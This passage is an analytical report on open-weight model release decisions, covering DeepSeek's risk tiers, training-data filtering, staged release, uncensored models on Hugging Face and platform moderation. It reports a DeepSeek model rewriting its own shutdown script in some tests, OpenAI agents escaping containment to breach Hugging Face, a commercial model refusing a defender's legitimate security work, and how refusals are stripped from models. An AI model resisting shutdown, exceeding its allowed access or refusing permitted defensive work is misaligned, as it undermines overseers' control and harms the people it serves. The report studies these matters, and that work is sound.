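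On some tasks there may be no gap left. In July 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked first in blind tests on a web-design leaderboard, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organization. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed companies to release such capable weights. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument too. Its closed models compete with cheaper ones that customers can run themselves, as Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

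### DeepSeek's three tiers

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks. According to the Chinese news report *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026), the policy aims to manage the risks of publishing weights while preserving the benefits, rather than treating openness as a risk in itself.

DeepSeek approves a hosted service and a weight release separately. In each of four risk areas, it compares the new model with the strongest open-weight model and with leading closed models, then assigns a tier:

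| Tier | Capability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety evaluation |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, safeguards, a test without guardrails, consideration of a staged release, and committee approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | No release unless the red-line analysis finds a documented safety margin, plus committee approval |

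TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that a model's overall benchmark ranking doesn't determine its tier. A model with mediocre average scores can therefore reach L3 because of its hacking ability alone.

Each model also has to pass tests without the filters that DeepSeek runs on its own servers. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the safety organization Concordia AI found a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters and 40% without them. Testing only the hosted service would have missed most of that behavior.

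Another Chinese reporter, 程 (2026), gives the fullest account of the policy in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. For each danger, DeepSeek plans to record the severity, likelihood and uncertainty, as well as the release's marginal and cumulative contributions. Recording the cumulative contribution could reveal the gradual increase in risk that Wallace and colleagues describe.

The tiers could miss it, because they depend on what other companies have released. Suppose the best open model scores 60 on a hacking test, the best closed model 80 and DeepSeek's new model 70. The new model is in L2 and needs the red-line analysis. If a rival then releases an open model that scores 72, DeepSeek's unchanged model drops to L1 and no longer needs the analysis. This makes sense as a measure of marginal risk, since the rival has already made the ability available. But it also means that a rival's reckless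 release can exempt DeepSeek's model from the analysis.

*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Members come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and they can invite outside experts. DeepSeek also keeps the people who evaluate a model organizationally separate from those who manage its release. Still, everyone with the final say works for DeepSeek, which wants to publish the model.

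One part of the policy conflicts with DeepSeek's current practice. 程 reports that the license and acceptable use terms are supposed to cover the harms in all four risk areas, but DeepSeek usually uses the MIT license, which doesn't prohibit any use. To follow its policy, the company would have to either attach binding terms to its weights and give up some of the openness it promises, or rely on terms that may not bind anyone.

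### Can a developer remove only the dangerous abilities?

Deciding whether to release weights would be easier if a model could be excellent at ordinary science but useless for building weapons. Training a model to refuse doesn't achieve this, because the knowledge remains and an attacker can remove the refusals, as OpenAI did. Developers can also try to keep the model from learning hazardous knowledge by filtering its training data. Before training, a program removes documents containing hazardous material, such as detailed discussions of how to make a virus more dangerous.

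In some experiments, researchers trained otherwise similar models with and without documents on dual-use biology, meaning research that could help either cure or harm people. The models trained without these documents did about as well on general tests, and still knew little about biological threats after further training on such material. But a model could keep its average score on general tests, such as mathematics and reading, while getting worse at helping a vaccine researcher, who needs some of the same documents as an attacker. To measure the full loss, researchers would have to test harmless biology separately, with questions that specialists ask.

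OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data with a tool it had built for GPT-4o, and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. To see whether the halving had worked, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI hadn't cut in this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing requests, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, which suggests that halving the text had not made it less capable in biology.

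So halving the ordinary biology text apparently neither reduced capability nor improved safety. Other differences between the two models could have hidden a small effect, and half of a very large collection may still contain every important fact at least once. The comparison also provides little evidence about the filter for hazardous material, because OpenAI didn't train a version without that filter or put the removed documents back. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that adding them back might have made gpt-oss more dangerous. They also suggest, more hopefully, that if removing ordinary biology text makes little difference, an attacker may gain little by adding more of it.

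The case for filtering dangerous material out of training data is weaker when a model can browse the web, because a model that can find and understand a document doesn't need to have seen it in training. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in their malicious biology model to browsing and the removal of refusals. Filtering still makes an attacker do more work, especially when the dangerous details are hard to find or depend on experience that few people write down.

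Dangerous ability is even harder to separate from ordinary ability in hacking. gpt-oss's failures on the hacking tests came mostly from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up too early on a promising approach. Fixing those weaknesses would make the model better at office work and programming, and probably at hacking too, even if the developer had filtered hacking manuals out of its training data.

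Thinking Machines Lab says it is an open research question whether dangerous capabilities can be separated from general intelligence. It hopes to reduce mainly the capabilities that depend on specialized knowledge, either by filtering training data or by further training. It says this might fail because a model that reasons well could work out what the filter removed, and because dangerous and ordinary technical knowledge may overlap too much to separate cleanly. The gpt-oss results suggest that the company should expect more success in reducing capabilities related to biological weapons than in reducing hacking capabilities.

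### The case for publishing weights

DeepSeek argues that open weights speed up research and economic innovation, let outsiders check how a model behaves, and allow organizations to keep sensitive data on their own computers. It adds that defenders can adapt open models to their needs, which makes everyone less dependent on a few closed systems. Thinking Machines Lab worries that without strong open models, a handful of companies would hold most of the expertise in training AI, leaving everyone else less able to understand or govern it.

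Research on refusals is a good example of how releasing weights can help science. By studying open weights, scientists learned how shallow trained refusals are. They found that they could remove refusals by altering a single direction in a model's internal activity, and that much of the safety training affected only the first few words of a response. These findings help attackers, but they also gave developers a reason not to rely on refusals.

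However, attackers get the same weights as defenders and may be able to use them faster. A hospital has to fix every important flaw in its systems, which can take months of testing, while an intruder needs only one flaw that the hospital missed. Thinking Machines Lab concedes that nobody knows which side open weights would help more.

Supporters of releasing weights can reply that defenders benefit from being able to change a model. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to make gpt-oss-safeguard, which helps developers classify harmful content. These cases don't show that everyone needs a permanent copy of a model, since a company can let approved users fine-tune one on its servers.

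*Beyond Release* (Solaiman et al., 2025) distinguishes release from access. Release concerns which parts of a system a developer makes available. Access concerns whether people can use those parts in practice, which depends on their equipment and skills and on how well the system suits their needs. Anyone may download Inkling's full weights, but few can afford the computers to run them, while a teenager with a phone can use a closed chatbot whose weights were never released. Developers who defend publishing weights by pointing to poor schools or small hospitals should therefore explain how these institutions would run the model, and those who call a release dangerous should explain which attackers could run it.

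### The case for stages

In a staged release, a developer might first let a few security teams use the model on its servers, then open the service to the public, then offer fine-tuning and finally publish the weights. Thinking Machines Lab proposes choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. It stresses that the steps needn't end with publication, and that a model it holds back today could become safe to publish once defenses improve.

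A release is staged only if some finding would stop the next step, so a schedule alone isn't enough. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and uploaded the weights on July 27, a day earlier than planned. Those 11 days could have helped defenders prepare, but Moonshot had set the publication date in advance, which suggests it had mostly decided to release the weights.

During a staged release, criminals have a reason to behave well or stay away while the company monitors its users, since they can wait for the weights. A trial period with little visible misuse is therefore weak evidence of safety after release, and extending the trial doesn't fix this. Stages are more useful for giving defenders time to act, because flaws that software companies repair before the weights are released stay repaired.

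Thinking Machines Lab also has a financial interest in this proposal. In one of the intermediate stages, users fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, and the company's example is its own Tinker service. Fortune (2026) reports that the company makes its money from Tinker, whose customers include the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, and doesn't aim to make money from Inkling. The stage may still be a good idea, since the company can monitor users and cut them off. But the longer a model stays at this stage, the longer anyone who wants to fine-tune it has to pay.

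### The case for withholding weights

The argument for keeping the most capable weights private is that developers can't correct the mistake of publishing too early. If they wait too long, they lose some benefits but can still publish later. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues for stricter conditions as capability rises, and says developers might eventually limit some weights to verified users.

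Opponents reply, as the deepfake developers did, that someone else will soon publish something similar. This argument is convincing for a model like Inkling, which trailed other open models when it came out, but much less so for a model that leads the field, because others must build a comparable model before they can publish one. In that case, even a few months' delay could matter if defenders use the time.

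A more serious objection to withholding weights is that it concentrates power in the company that keeps them. The company can still use the model, choose who else gets access and raise the price. Supervised access to the weights would let outside researchers study the model's dangers, but the company would still choose the researchers. Withholding weights reduces misuse by strangers, but the public then has to trust the company.

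Publishing weights is easiest to defend when equally capable weights are already available, and withholding them is easiest to defend when the model would give attackers a new capability that defenders aren't ready for. Staged release makes the most sense for models between these cases, when a few months of testing and fixes could change the decision. DeepSeek's tiers roughly follow this pattern.

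### Could any of these rules have stopped a release?

The public record of the five cases contains no final refusal to publish weights. It helps to ask what result would have led a developer to refuse, because a rule that every model would pass gives no protection, however carefully the developer applies it.

OpenAI held GPT-2 back for nine months, which shows that its concern affected what it did. But it did not say publicly how much misuse would have kept the full model private. A wave of spam from the smaller versions might have stopped the release or only delayed it again.

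OpenAI's gpt-oss could plausibly have failed its pre-release safety tests. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product released a few weeks earlier, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. If malicious training had brought gpt-oss to the same level, the company would have had to withhold it or explain why it had ignored its own tests. The delay in releasing it also suggests that the outcome wasn't decided in advance. Outsiders can't tell how close gpt-oss came to failing, because OpenAI hasn't published its thresholds or quantified what would count as "significantly" advancing open models.

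Thinking Machines Lab would presumably have held Inkling back if its fine-tuned versions had been much more dangerous than other open models. There is some evidence that the company doesn't release weights automatically. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that when the company released Inkling's weights, it only previewed the smaller Inkling-Small, whose weights were to follow after testing. But two weeks after releasing Inkling, the company was still planning to write its "stop conditions", the findings that would pause a release, so nobody can check the decision to release Inkling against them.

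DeepSeek has the clearest rule. It keeps an L3 model private unless it finds a reason to publish it. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). But the company hasn't promised to publish its analysis of the safety margin, and it relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits, so an ethics committee could approve everything and still formally comply with the policy.

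The policy would probably not have stopped DeepSeek from releasing V4 Pro, whose safeguards failed in nearly every attack by low-skill testers. In July 2026, V4 Pro scored 64 on Terminal-Bench, far below the open model GLM 5.2's 82.7. If DeepSeek's hacking tests gave a similar ranking, V4 Pro would have been in tier L1 for hacking and needed no red-line analysis. The tiers are based on what a model can do, so weak refusals wouldn't have moved V4 Pro to a higher one. Ignoring refusals is defensible because anyone can remove them from open weights, but it gives DeepSeek little reason to improve them.

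Outsiders will soon have more information about DeepSeek's release decisions, because its future model cards must confirm that the company evaluated the model under the policy, summarize the results and give the reasons for releasing it. The most informative case would be if DeepSeek offered a model on its own servers but withheld the weights, and explained which risk area led to that decision. Without the explanation, people would have to guess whether the company withheld the weights to protect the public or to protect its revenue.

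## What happens when others modify or host the model?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people decide much of what happens to it. Some remove its refusals and post the result as an uncensored model, and the company hosting the files decides whether to keep that version online. These choices leave a public record too, in the names and model cards of the altered models and in the platform's rules and removals.

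### Counting uncensored models

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) used a program to search the names, tags and cards of models on Hugging Face for 18 terms, including "uncensored", "jailbreak", "unsafe", "roleplay" and forms of "abliterated", which describes models whose refusals someone has removed. Sokhansanj then dropped most models that don't generate text but kept doubtful cases. This left 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts as of September 9, 2025.

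These repositories made up about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on the site. Together they had at least 43.1 million downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million of one popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Downloads don't reliably indicate the number of users, because a rented server may download the same model every time it starts.

The number of new uncensored models per month grew fastest in the second half of 2024, and growth slowed in 2025. Jumps tended to follow major releases, so people who alter models seem to work on whatever has just come out. About half of the repositories were derived from Meta's Llama. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 16.6% of repositories created before March 2025 and 32.1% of those created afterward.

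A few accounts supply most of the downloads:

| Accounts | Share of tracked downloads |
|---|---|
| Top 5 | 60.6% |
| Top 10 | 76.8% |
| Top 20 | 85.8% |

The study's abstract attributes the 60% to the top 5% of accounts, which must be an error. Five percent of 1,303 accounts is 65, and the top 65 can't have a smaller share than the top 20.

The number of repositories overstates the number of separate decisions to remove safeguards. If one person removes a model's refusals and four others repackage the result, the search finds five repositories. One account, mradermacher, hosts 1,593 of the repositories, and several of the busiest accounts seem to specialize in converting models to other formats. More than half of the repositories contain files in GGUF, a format suited to home computers.

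The keywords can also produce false matches. "Roleplay" may describe a storytelling model that still refuses dangerous requests, and "unsafe" may come from an ordinary warning in a model card. Sokhansanj acknowledges that the search misses altered models with neutral names and descriptions.

Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models labeled "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" (the name of a tool for removing refusals) in July 2026, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), a report for the news site Transformer. This count seems smaller than the earlier one, but it doesn't show a decline because it covers three labels rather than 18 search terms. The platform kept growing, and had 3,273,389 public model repositories on November 26, 2026, when a security researcher scanned all of them for malware, according to *Five Malicious AI Models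 on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026).

The scan found five malicious repositories, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. In the largest campaign, an account had uploaded two "uncensored" models with a Windows program hidden in the files. Hugging Face disabled all five repositories, but a copy of one remained on Ollama, another source of downloadable models. Besides the risk of misuse, then, people looking for models without safeguards may put their own computers at risk.

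### How the altered models behave

Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and five originals on 50 requests meant to trigger a refusal. On average, the originals complied with 19.2% of the requests and the altered models with 80.0%. Model size made little difference, and an altered model with 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, ranked sixth for compliance. GPT-5 classified the answers, and its classifications matched Sokhansanj's own on 99.3% of a sample of 300.

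The 80% figure covers very different kinds of request. At least 14 of the 50 requests concerned rules specific to China, including one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Many people outside China would see a refusal to write that poem as a fault. The results for instructions such as phishing scripts are more informative about misuse. Compliance with those requests rose from almost nothing to more than 75%, though this only measures whether the model answered, not whether the instructions would have worked.

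Sokhansanj concludes that people can remove safeguards without giving up capability. The study's own evidence is that only 0.6% of the altered models' responses were errors and 2.6% were nonsense. This shows that the models could still write coherent text, but they may have become worse at other tasks, such as programming. Better evidence comes from earlier research that Sokhansanj cites, which found little loss on general benchmarks. If that holds for newer models, the makers of uncensored versions can remove safeguards with almost no loss of capability.

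### Makers' reasons and developers' terms

Makers of uncensored models tend to advertise what a model will do rather than explain why anyone should have it. Stokel-Walker gives several examples from Hugging Face. An account called Audnai offers an altered version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, and claims it refuses just 7.5% of harmful requests, a figure the original developer would want to be high. Another account, dealignai, describes its version of the same model as "built for offensive cybersecurity". Its makers claim it has produced working ransomware, programs that record what people type, and tools for brute-force attacks, which try one password after another.

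"Offensive" has an innocent meaning here, since companies hire security testers to attack their systems and report the flaws. *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says that Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that unrestricted models help these testers investigate weaknesses. But criminals can download the same file, and a model card that names ransomware as an achievement doesn't help the platform distinguish them from testers.

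Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the Heretic tool, calls safety training "censorship" and says that removing it simply "turns a model into an answering machine". Weidmann claims, according to 何, that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. He has an interest in saying so, and download counts can't confirm it. Some of the demand probably comes from people like the gpt-oss users who were tired of the model refusing harmless requests.

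The original developers often allow these changes. The licenses for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and most Qwen models let anyone modify the models in any way, including by undoing any training to refuse requests.

Meta's stricter terms for Llama still apply to an altered copy, regardless of the terms listed on its model card. People altered Llama more than any other model family, so the terms clearly didn't stop them. But Llama was also one of the most popular models to build on, so this doesn't prove that the terms had no effect.

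### What a hosting platform can do

*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes three ways a platform can judge a model: by its maker's intention, by harm it has already caused, or by what it could do. Intention is the easiest to check, because moderators can often read it from the title and model card. They would have to follow events outside the platform to learn about actual harm, and test the model or trust someone else's tests to judge its capability.

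Hugging Face had no content policy for models when it faced its best-known case. In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on posts from /pol/, a board on the forum 4chan known for racism and far-right extremism. He let the new model, GPT-4chan, post on /pol/ more than 30,000 times and uploaded it to Hugging Face, where visitors could download it or try it on the page.

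Three days later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" on the model's discussion page. He still offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and turned off the features that let people use it without technical skill. Researchers could still have studied it under those terms. The staff eventually blocked all access. One user objected that "a model is a tool".

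This is one of the few public threads in which someone with authority over a model names a concern, proposes a compromise and says what would resolve the concern. It contains most of the information needed for a record of a value tradeoff, though it is less clear why the compromise was abandoned than why it was offered.

In 2023, Hugging Face removed two repositories related to China's leader, Xi Jinping, at least one of which apparently let users make Xi sing. Staff said they did so because the license of the underlying voice software prohibited political activities. The company first redacted the takedown request, then said after press coverage that the rights holder had made it. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether the Chinese government had applied pressure. GitHub had received similar requests from China in 2021 and apparently refused to remove the material worldwide.

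In this case, unusually, the use restriction worked, but it blocked what may have been political satire, which is lawful in many countries. Critics object to such terms for this reason. A platform that promises to enforce every license also has to interpret whatever terms its users write.

GitHub faced a harder case in 2021, when it removed code showing how to exploit flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email system. Hackers were already using the flaws. But researchers routinely publish such code once a fix is available, and Microsoft owns GitHub, so critics suspected GitHub of protecting Microsoft. GitHub then proposed to remove malware that supported ongoing attacks. After consulting users, it adopted a narrower rule against using its servers to deliver malware in an attack. The rule allows most security research but does little to stop an attacker who downloads a tool and uses it elsewhere.

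The measures available to a platform differ in how much access they leave:

| Measure | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or label | The disclaimers Delangue wanted for GPT-4chan | Anyone can ignore it |
| Turning off online use | Delangue's proposal for the same model | Skilled users can still download the weights |
| Gate | Conditions on one of Audnai's models | The person who altered the model sets the conditions |
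| Removal | GPT-4chan | Existing copies remain |

### Hugging Face's rule on hacking models

The company now has detailed rules. Its August 2023 policy prohibited content that attempts to generate code "designed to disrupt, damage or gain unauthorized access to a computer system", and Stokel-Walker describes the policy in force in November 2026 in similar terms. Because of the word "designed", the rule is largely about intention. An uncensored general-purpose model can write malicious code even if nobody designed it to, so the policy doesn't clearly forbid such a model.

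Hugging Face's decisions are hard to reconcile even with that reading. In early October 2026, it removed a version of GLM-5.3 that Audnai had labeled "abliterated for offensive cyber". It left up another of Audnai's altered GLM-5.3 models, which didn't have those words in its title and which users could get by accepting some conditions. A policy based only on stated purpose would explain that difference, but not why the dealignai model, whose card was about offensive cybersecurity and ransomware, was still available when Stokel-Walker's report appeared on November 11. The company did not respond when asked why it had removed one model and left others.

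The platform may not have reviewed the other models, or it may have accepted that they were for security testing. Either way, a rule based on stated purpose gives makers a reason to describe their models less frankly. They could upload the same weights again under a blander name. The platform would then look safer, but researchers would lose one of their few sources on what makers intend.

Woodward thinks there is a difference between letting skilled criminals remove safeguards themselves and giving everyone a finished model. Much depends on how easy the unrestricted copy is to find, as with the deepfake developers' filter. Because 20 accounts supplied nearly 86% of downloads of uncensored models in 2025, Hugging Face could probably reduce easy access by acting against a few account holders. They could move elsewhere, but other services may be less convenient. In October 2025, only one of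 the 529 models on OpenRouter, a large service for using hosted models, was uncensored.

Experts disagree about what the platform should aim for. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits of models without safeguards don't justify the risks, according to 何. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how refusals work, told Transformer of feeling "a bit torn". Arditi wants researchers to look for ways to customize models without removing nearly all their safeguards. This might give users fewer pointless refusals while still denying them help with ransomware.

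### Nvidia's planned purchase

Hugging Face may soon belong to Nvidia, which has its own models to protect. Nvidia's chief executive announced on September 3, 2026 that the company had agreed to buy the platform for about $12.9 billion (Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). Huang promised that the site would remain open to models "from every model builder" and wouldn't require Nvidia's hardware. He mentioned improving safety but didn't say what would happen to uncensored models.

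Nvidia's $12.9 billion deal for Hugging Face has not closed, although Stokel-Walker describes it as complete. In October, the US Justice Department was asking whether the deal would give Nvidia control over an important channel for distributing AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). On December 4, Nvidia still expected to close the deal in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*, 2026).

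Nvidia has published more than 500 models on Hugging Face, and one of the 20 uncensored models in Sokhansanj's tests was a version of its Nemotron. GitHub's experience suggests that if Nvidia owned Hugging Face and the site removed that model but kept altered versions of Llama and Qwen, people would suspect favoritism, even if the staff had good safety reasons. Publishing the reasons for each removal would make it easier to check whether they were right.

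### How creators of image models respond to rules

Rules also depend on the people who have to follow them. *Policy or Community?* (Kang, Lin and Hwang, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people in the United States who fine-tune image models and share them online. Seventeen did this as a hobby alongside other jobs. The researchers showed participants a guideline based on the rules of Civitai, a large site for image models. The guideline prohibited models for depicting minors, real people or illegal explicit content.

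All 19 participants recognized that models for making child sexual abuse images or realistic pictures of identifiable people could cause further harm. Twelve wanted platforms to take firm action against models capable of serious harm. The other seven had reservations about strict rules, mainly because they couldn't be sure their own models were safe. Creators usually start with someone else's model and often combine several, so they may not know what their model has learned. After release, they can't see most of what people do with it. One participant discovered that others had used a model to make pornography against the creator's wishes.

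The guideline listed results to avoid but gave creators no reliable way to check for them. Some participants tried a few risky prompts before using another person's model, which can reveal a problem but can't rule one out. They asked for clearer instructions and examples. If creators can't check whether they are complying, stricter penalties may discourage careful people more than they prevent harmful models.

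Others objected to what the rules would prevent. One participant made models for soccer memes, which need pictures of real players, and thought a ban on depicting real people would be unfair to this humor. The same person supported restrictions to protect minors and prevent hate speech, so not all participants can be sorted into supporters and opponents of moderation. Another said "ethics are boring" and explained that audiences want sexually or politically offensive images, which gives creators a reason to supply them.

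Most participants paid more attention to their own communities, often private Discord servers. These communities could remove members for copying another person's model or failing to give credit. But one participant reported that their group didn't strictly enforce rules against explicit content unless it harmed a member. These communities seem to protect creators from each other better than they protect strangers whose faces appear in the images. Six participants shared models only with small groups they trusted, where platform moderators and researchers wouldn't see the models.

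Kang and colleagues also found that participants valued tools for documenting a model's origins partly because the tools could promote their names or protect them from blame. The credits and warnings on a model card may therefore serve as advertising as well as disclosure.

The interviews can't show how common any of these views is. Participants came from online communities and personal referrals, and the researchers noticed in trial interviews that people tended to give socially acceptable answers about responsibility. The participants also worked with images, where originality and copyright probably matter more than they do to someone who removes refusals from a language model.

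### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face said an autonomous AI agent system carried out the attack through tens of thousands of actions, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). Over a weekend, the agents uploaded a malicious dataset and exploited flaws in the software that processes datasets. They then gained wider access and stole credentials for cloud services and other internal systems.

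The company said it had seen no evidence that the attacker had tampered with public models or datasets. Tampering would have been serious because an altered file could have reached many of the site's users. However, this was the company's own assessment a few days after the attack, which is weaker evidence than a completed investigation.

When Hugging Face tried to use a commercial model to help defend itself, the model refused, so the company turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. Fortune (2026) drew this contrast in its headline and blamed the guardrails on American AI for hindering the defense. Told this way, the event supports open weights, since a defender with its own copy of a model doesn't need a provider's approval in an emergency. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the refusal was a real problem for its defense.

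Stokel-Walker used the same event to make the opposite point. The report opens with the irony that a company hacked by AI agents hosts thousands of models that could help almost anyone launch an AI-powered attack. It also quotes George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, who warned in November that frontier capability was now available to anyone "with no guardrails".

The event doesn't support either argument very well. The attacker was a set of models belonging to a company that could restrict who used them but failed to contain them during testing, rather than a stranger who had downloaded weights and removed the refusals. The intrusion is therefore good evidence that keeping weights private doesn't prevent every serious incident, but it provides no direct evidence about how dangerous uncensored models are.

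Tests of GLM-5.3 that Anthropic published in September 2026 provide better evidence on that question. Stokel-Walker reports that the model succeeded in 12% of attempts to write code exploiting known browser flaws, and that a version without safeguards complied with every harmful request in separate tests. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM, and updated browsers should protect people against the known flaws, which have already been fixed. Even so, an attacker can try many times, so a 12% success rate would be enough.

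Critics of open weights can reasonably reply that OpenAI could at least shut down its own models, while GLM's developer can't shut down a criminal's copy. Criminals are already carrying out autonomous attacks. Fortune reports that the security company Sysdig had documented a fully autonomous ransomware attack earlier that month, followed by a new version aimed at companies' trained AI models.

The episode shows that a refusal can block defenders' legitimate work at a bad moment. Open weights are one remedy, but a closed provider could also approve security teams in advance and give them a version that refuses less, much as Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. That would have helped Hugging Face only if it had been approved before the attack, and many small organizations might never be approved. The use of GLM 5.2 also doesn't show that defenders need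 uncensored copies.

It is also unclear how much GLM 5.2 contributed. Measuring that would require comparing the response with what the same team could have done using another model or none. One incident can't show how often commercial models refuse defenders' requests, or how often similar refusals stop attackers.

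## What does the public record leave out?

When Hugging Face removed one of Audnai's altered models in October 2026 and left another online, it gave no reason. Missing reasons are the easiest gap to notice in the public record, but a developer can also give a reason without evidence, publish evidence without saying what result would have changed its decision, or never revisit a decision.

### Four gaps

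| Gap | Example | What would fill it |
|---|---|---|
| A decision with no reason | Meta turns down applicants for Llama without telling them why | The criteria, and whether people can appeal |
| A reason with no evidence | Thinking Machines Lab says Inkling adds no material risk, but its model card has no scores for the version with suppressed refusals | Those scores, next to the same scores for other open models |
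| Evidence with no rule for acting on it | OpenAI published its tests of gpt-oss but not the scores that would have counted as High capability | The result that would have stopped the release |
| A decision never revisited | A made-up lab judges its model safe in January and leaves that verdict in the card after new attacks appear in June | A dated review, even if it changes nothing |

Publishing one kind of missing information doesn't make up for the lack of another. Llama applicants would learn nothing from extra benchmark scores, and a longer explanation from Thinking Machines Lab wouldn't let anyone check its estimate of risk. A missing rule for release decisions is the hardest gap to notice, because a report full of test results looks complete. *Beyond the Binary* argues that developers should tie release decisions to "concrete, testable safety criteria". Developers also need to set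 those criteria before they see the results. Otherwise, a company whose model scores 58 on a test of dangerous skills could then set the limit at 60.

Revisiting a decision achieves less once the weights are public, because the developer can't recall them. A later review can still lead the developer to correct the model card, warn users or train the next model differently. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends continuous monitoring after release, although modified copies are hard to trace once they spread.

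The framework also recommends that developers estimate the safety gap before training begins. The safety gap is the difference in dangerous abilities between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. It widens as models get larger, so choosing a model's size is partly a safety decision, and developers make it long before they open a repository.

### Why silence is ambiguous

If a lab publishes a model without mentioning a conflict between safety and capability, there may not have been one. A small model that sorts film reviews, for example, contains little dangerous knowledge to remove. But the lab may have argued about it in private, or someone may have deleted the discussion, and the repository could look the same in all three cases. It's also possible that no conflict arose only because nobody tested the model for anything dangerous.

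Archived pages are the best evidence of deletion, and comparisons over time can show what a developer has stopped disclosing. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024 the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it had used to train its flagship model, and the resulting carbon emissions, but in 2025 it disclosed none of these. Someone who looked only at 2025 might assume that the company had never measured them. The comparison doesn't explain the change. Archives also miss a lot because they copy most pages only occasionally, so a comment posted on Monday and hidden on Tuesday may leave no trace.

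Internal documents are better evidence of private arguments than public statements are. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) quotes a leaked memo in which Google developers warned that the company had "no moat" against open source. The memo recommended that Google own the ecosystem and benefit from open source work. Few companies would put that argument for openness in a model card. But a memo shows only what its writers wanted, not what the company decided, and people choose which documents to leak.

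Interviews can show whether anyone considered a conflict. The deepfake project's leader, for example, told interviewers about overlooking pornographic uses because the crash reports were helpful.

### What developers say about their own silence

For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 people who had documented generative AI models on GitHub or Hugging Face. Nine also let the researchers examine their documentation.

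Some developers described conflicts that their model cards would not show. One worked for a startup that makes efficient language models and thought it was technically possible to measure bias and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). But the startup had put efficiency first because efficiency results were easier to market. Another asked, "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses". One developer had trained on copyrighted data and feared legal trouble. Developers in that position might publish the size of a dataset but withhold details that could reveal a violation.

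Others hadn't looked for problems. One said they would evaluate whatever was "the easiest and most quantifiable to document", and considered toxicity and bias too hard because both differ between cultures. Another saw no need to report bias from a public dataset and guessed that other people were checking it, but if everyone assumes this, the dataset goes unchecked.

A detailed safety section can also mislead readers about how developers weighed the risks, because the developers may not have written it. One participant's team had removed content from people who opted out of its training data and had tried to make the model misbehave. But the organization's ethics team helped write the section on bias and risks, and the participant said it was the only part of the card that developers hadn't written. Users told the team that the section was good but not necessary.

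These accounts are fairly credible because several are unflattering to the people who gave them. They mostly explain why model cards for derivative models contain so little information. Fourteen of the 17 participants fine-tuned existing models, only two worked on foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on), and all were in the United States or the EU. The interviews are much weaker evidence of how Meta or DeepSeek makes decisions.

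Linåker and colleagues came closer to those decisions by interviewing 17 developers from 14 open language model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia, run by groups ranging from volunteers to large technology companies. Typically, a small, selected group did the early work and outsiders joined after release, so early arguments about safety tend to stay private. One exception is Marin, which conducts all its research in public from the first day and reviews proposed changes on GitHub, so if no argument about safety appears there, it's more likely that there wasn't one.

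The interviewees' reasons for openness included widening access to AI, promoting open science, supporting regional industries and covering neglected languages. Companies can have other reasons. Linåker and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg explaining that the more people use Llama, "the more the flywheel will spin for making Llama better". A researcher who sees only an open license can't tell which of these reasons the developer had.

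### What the Transparency Index finds

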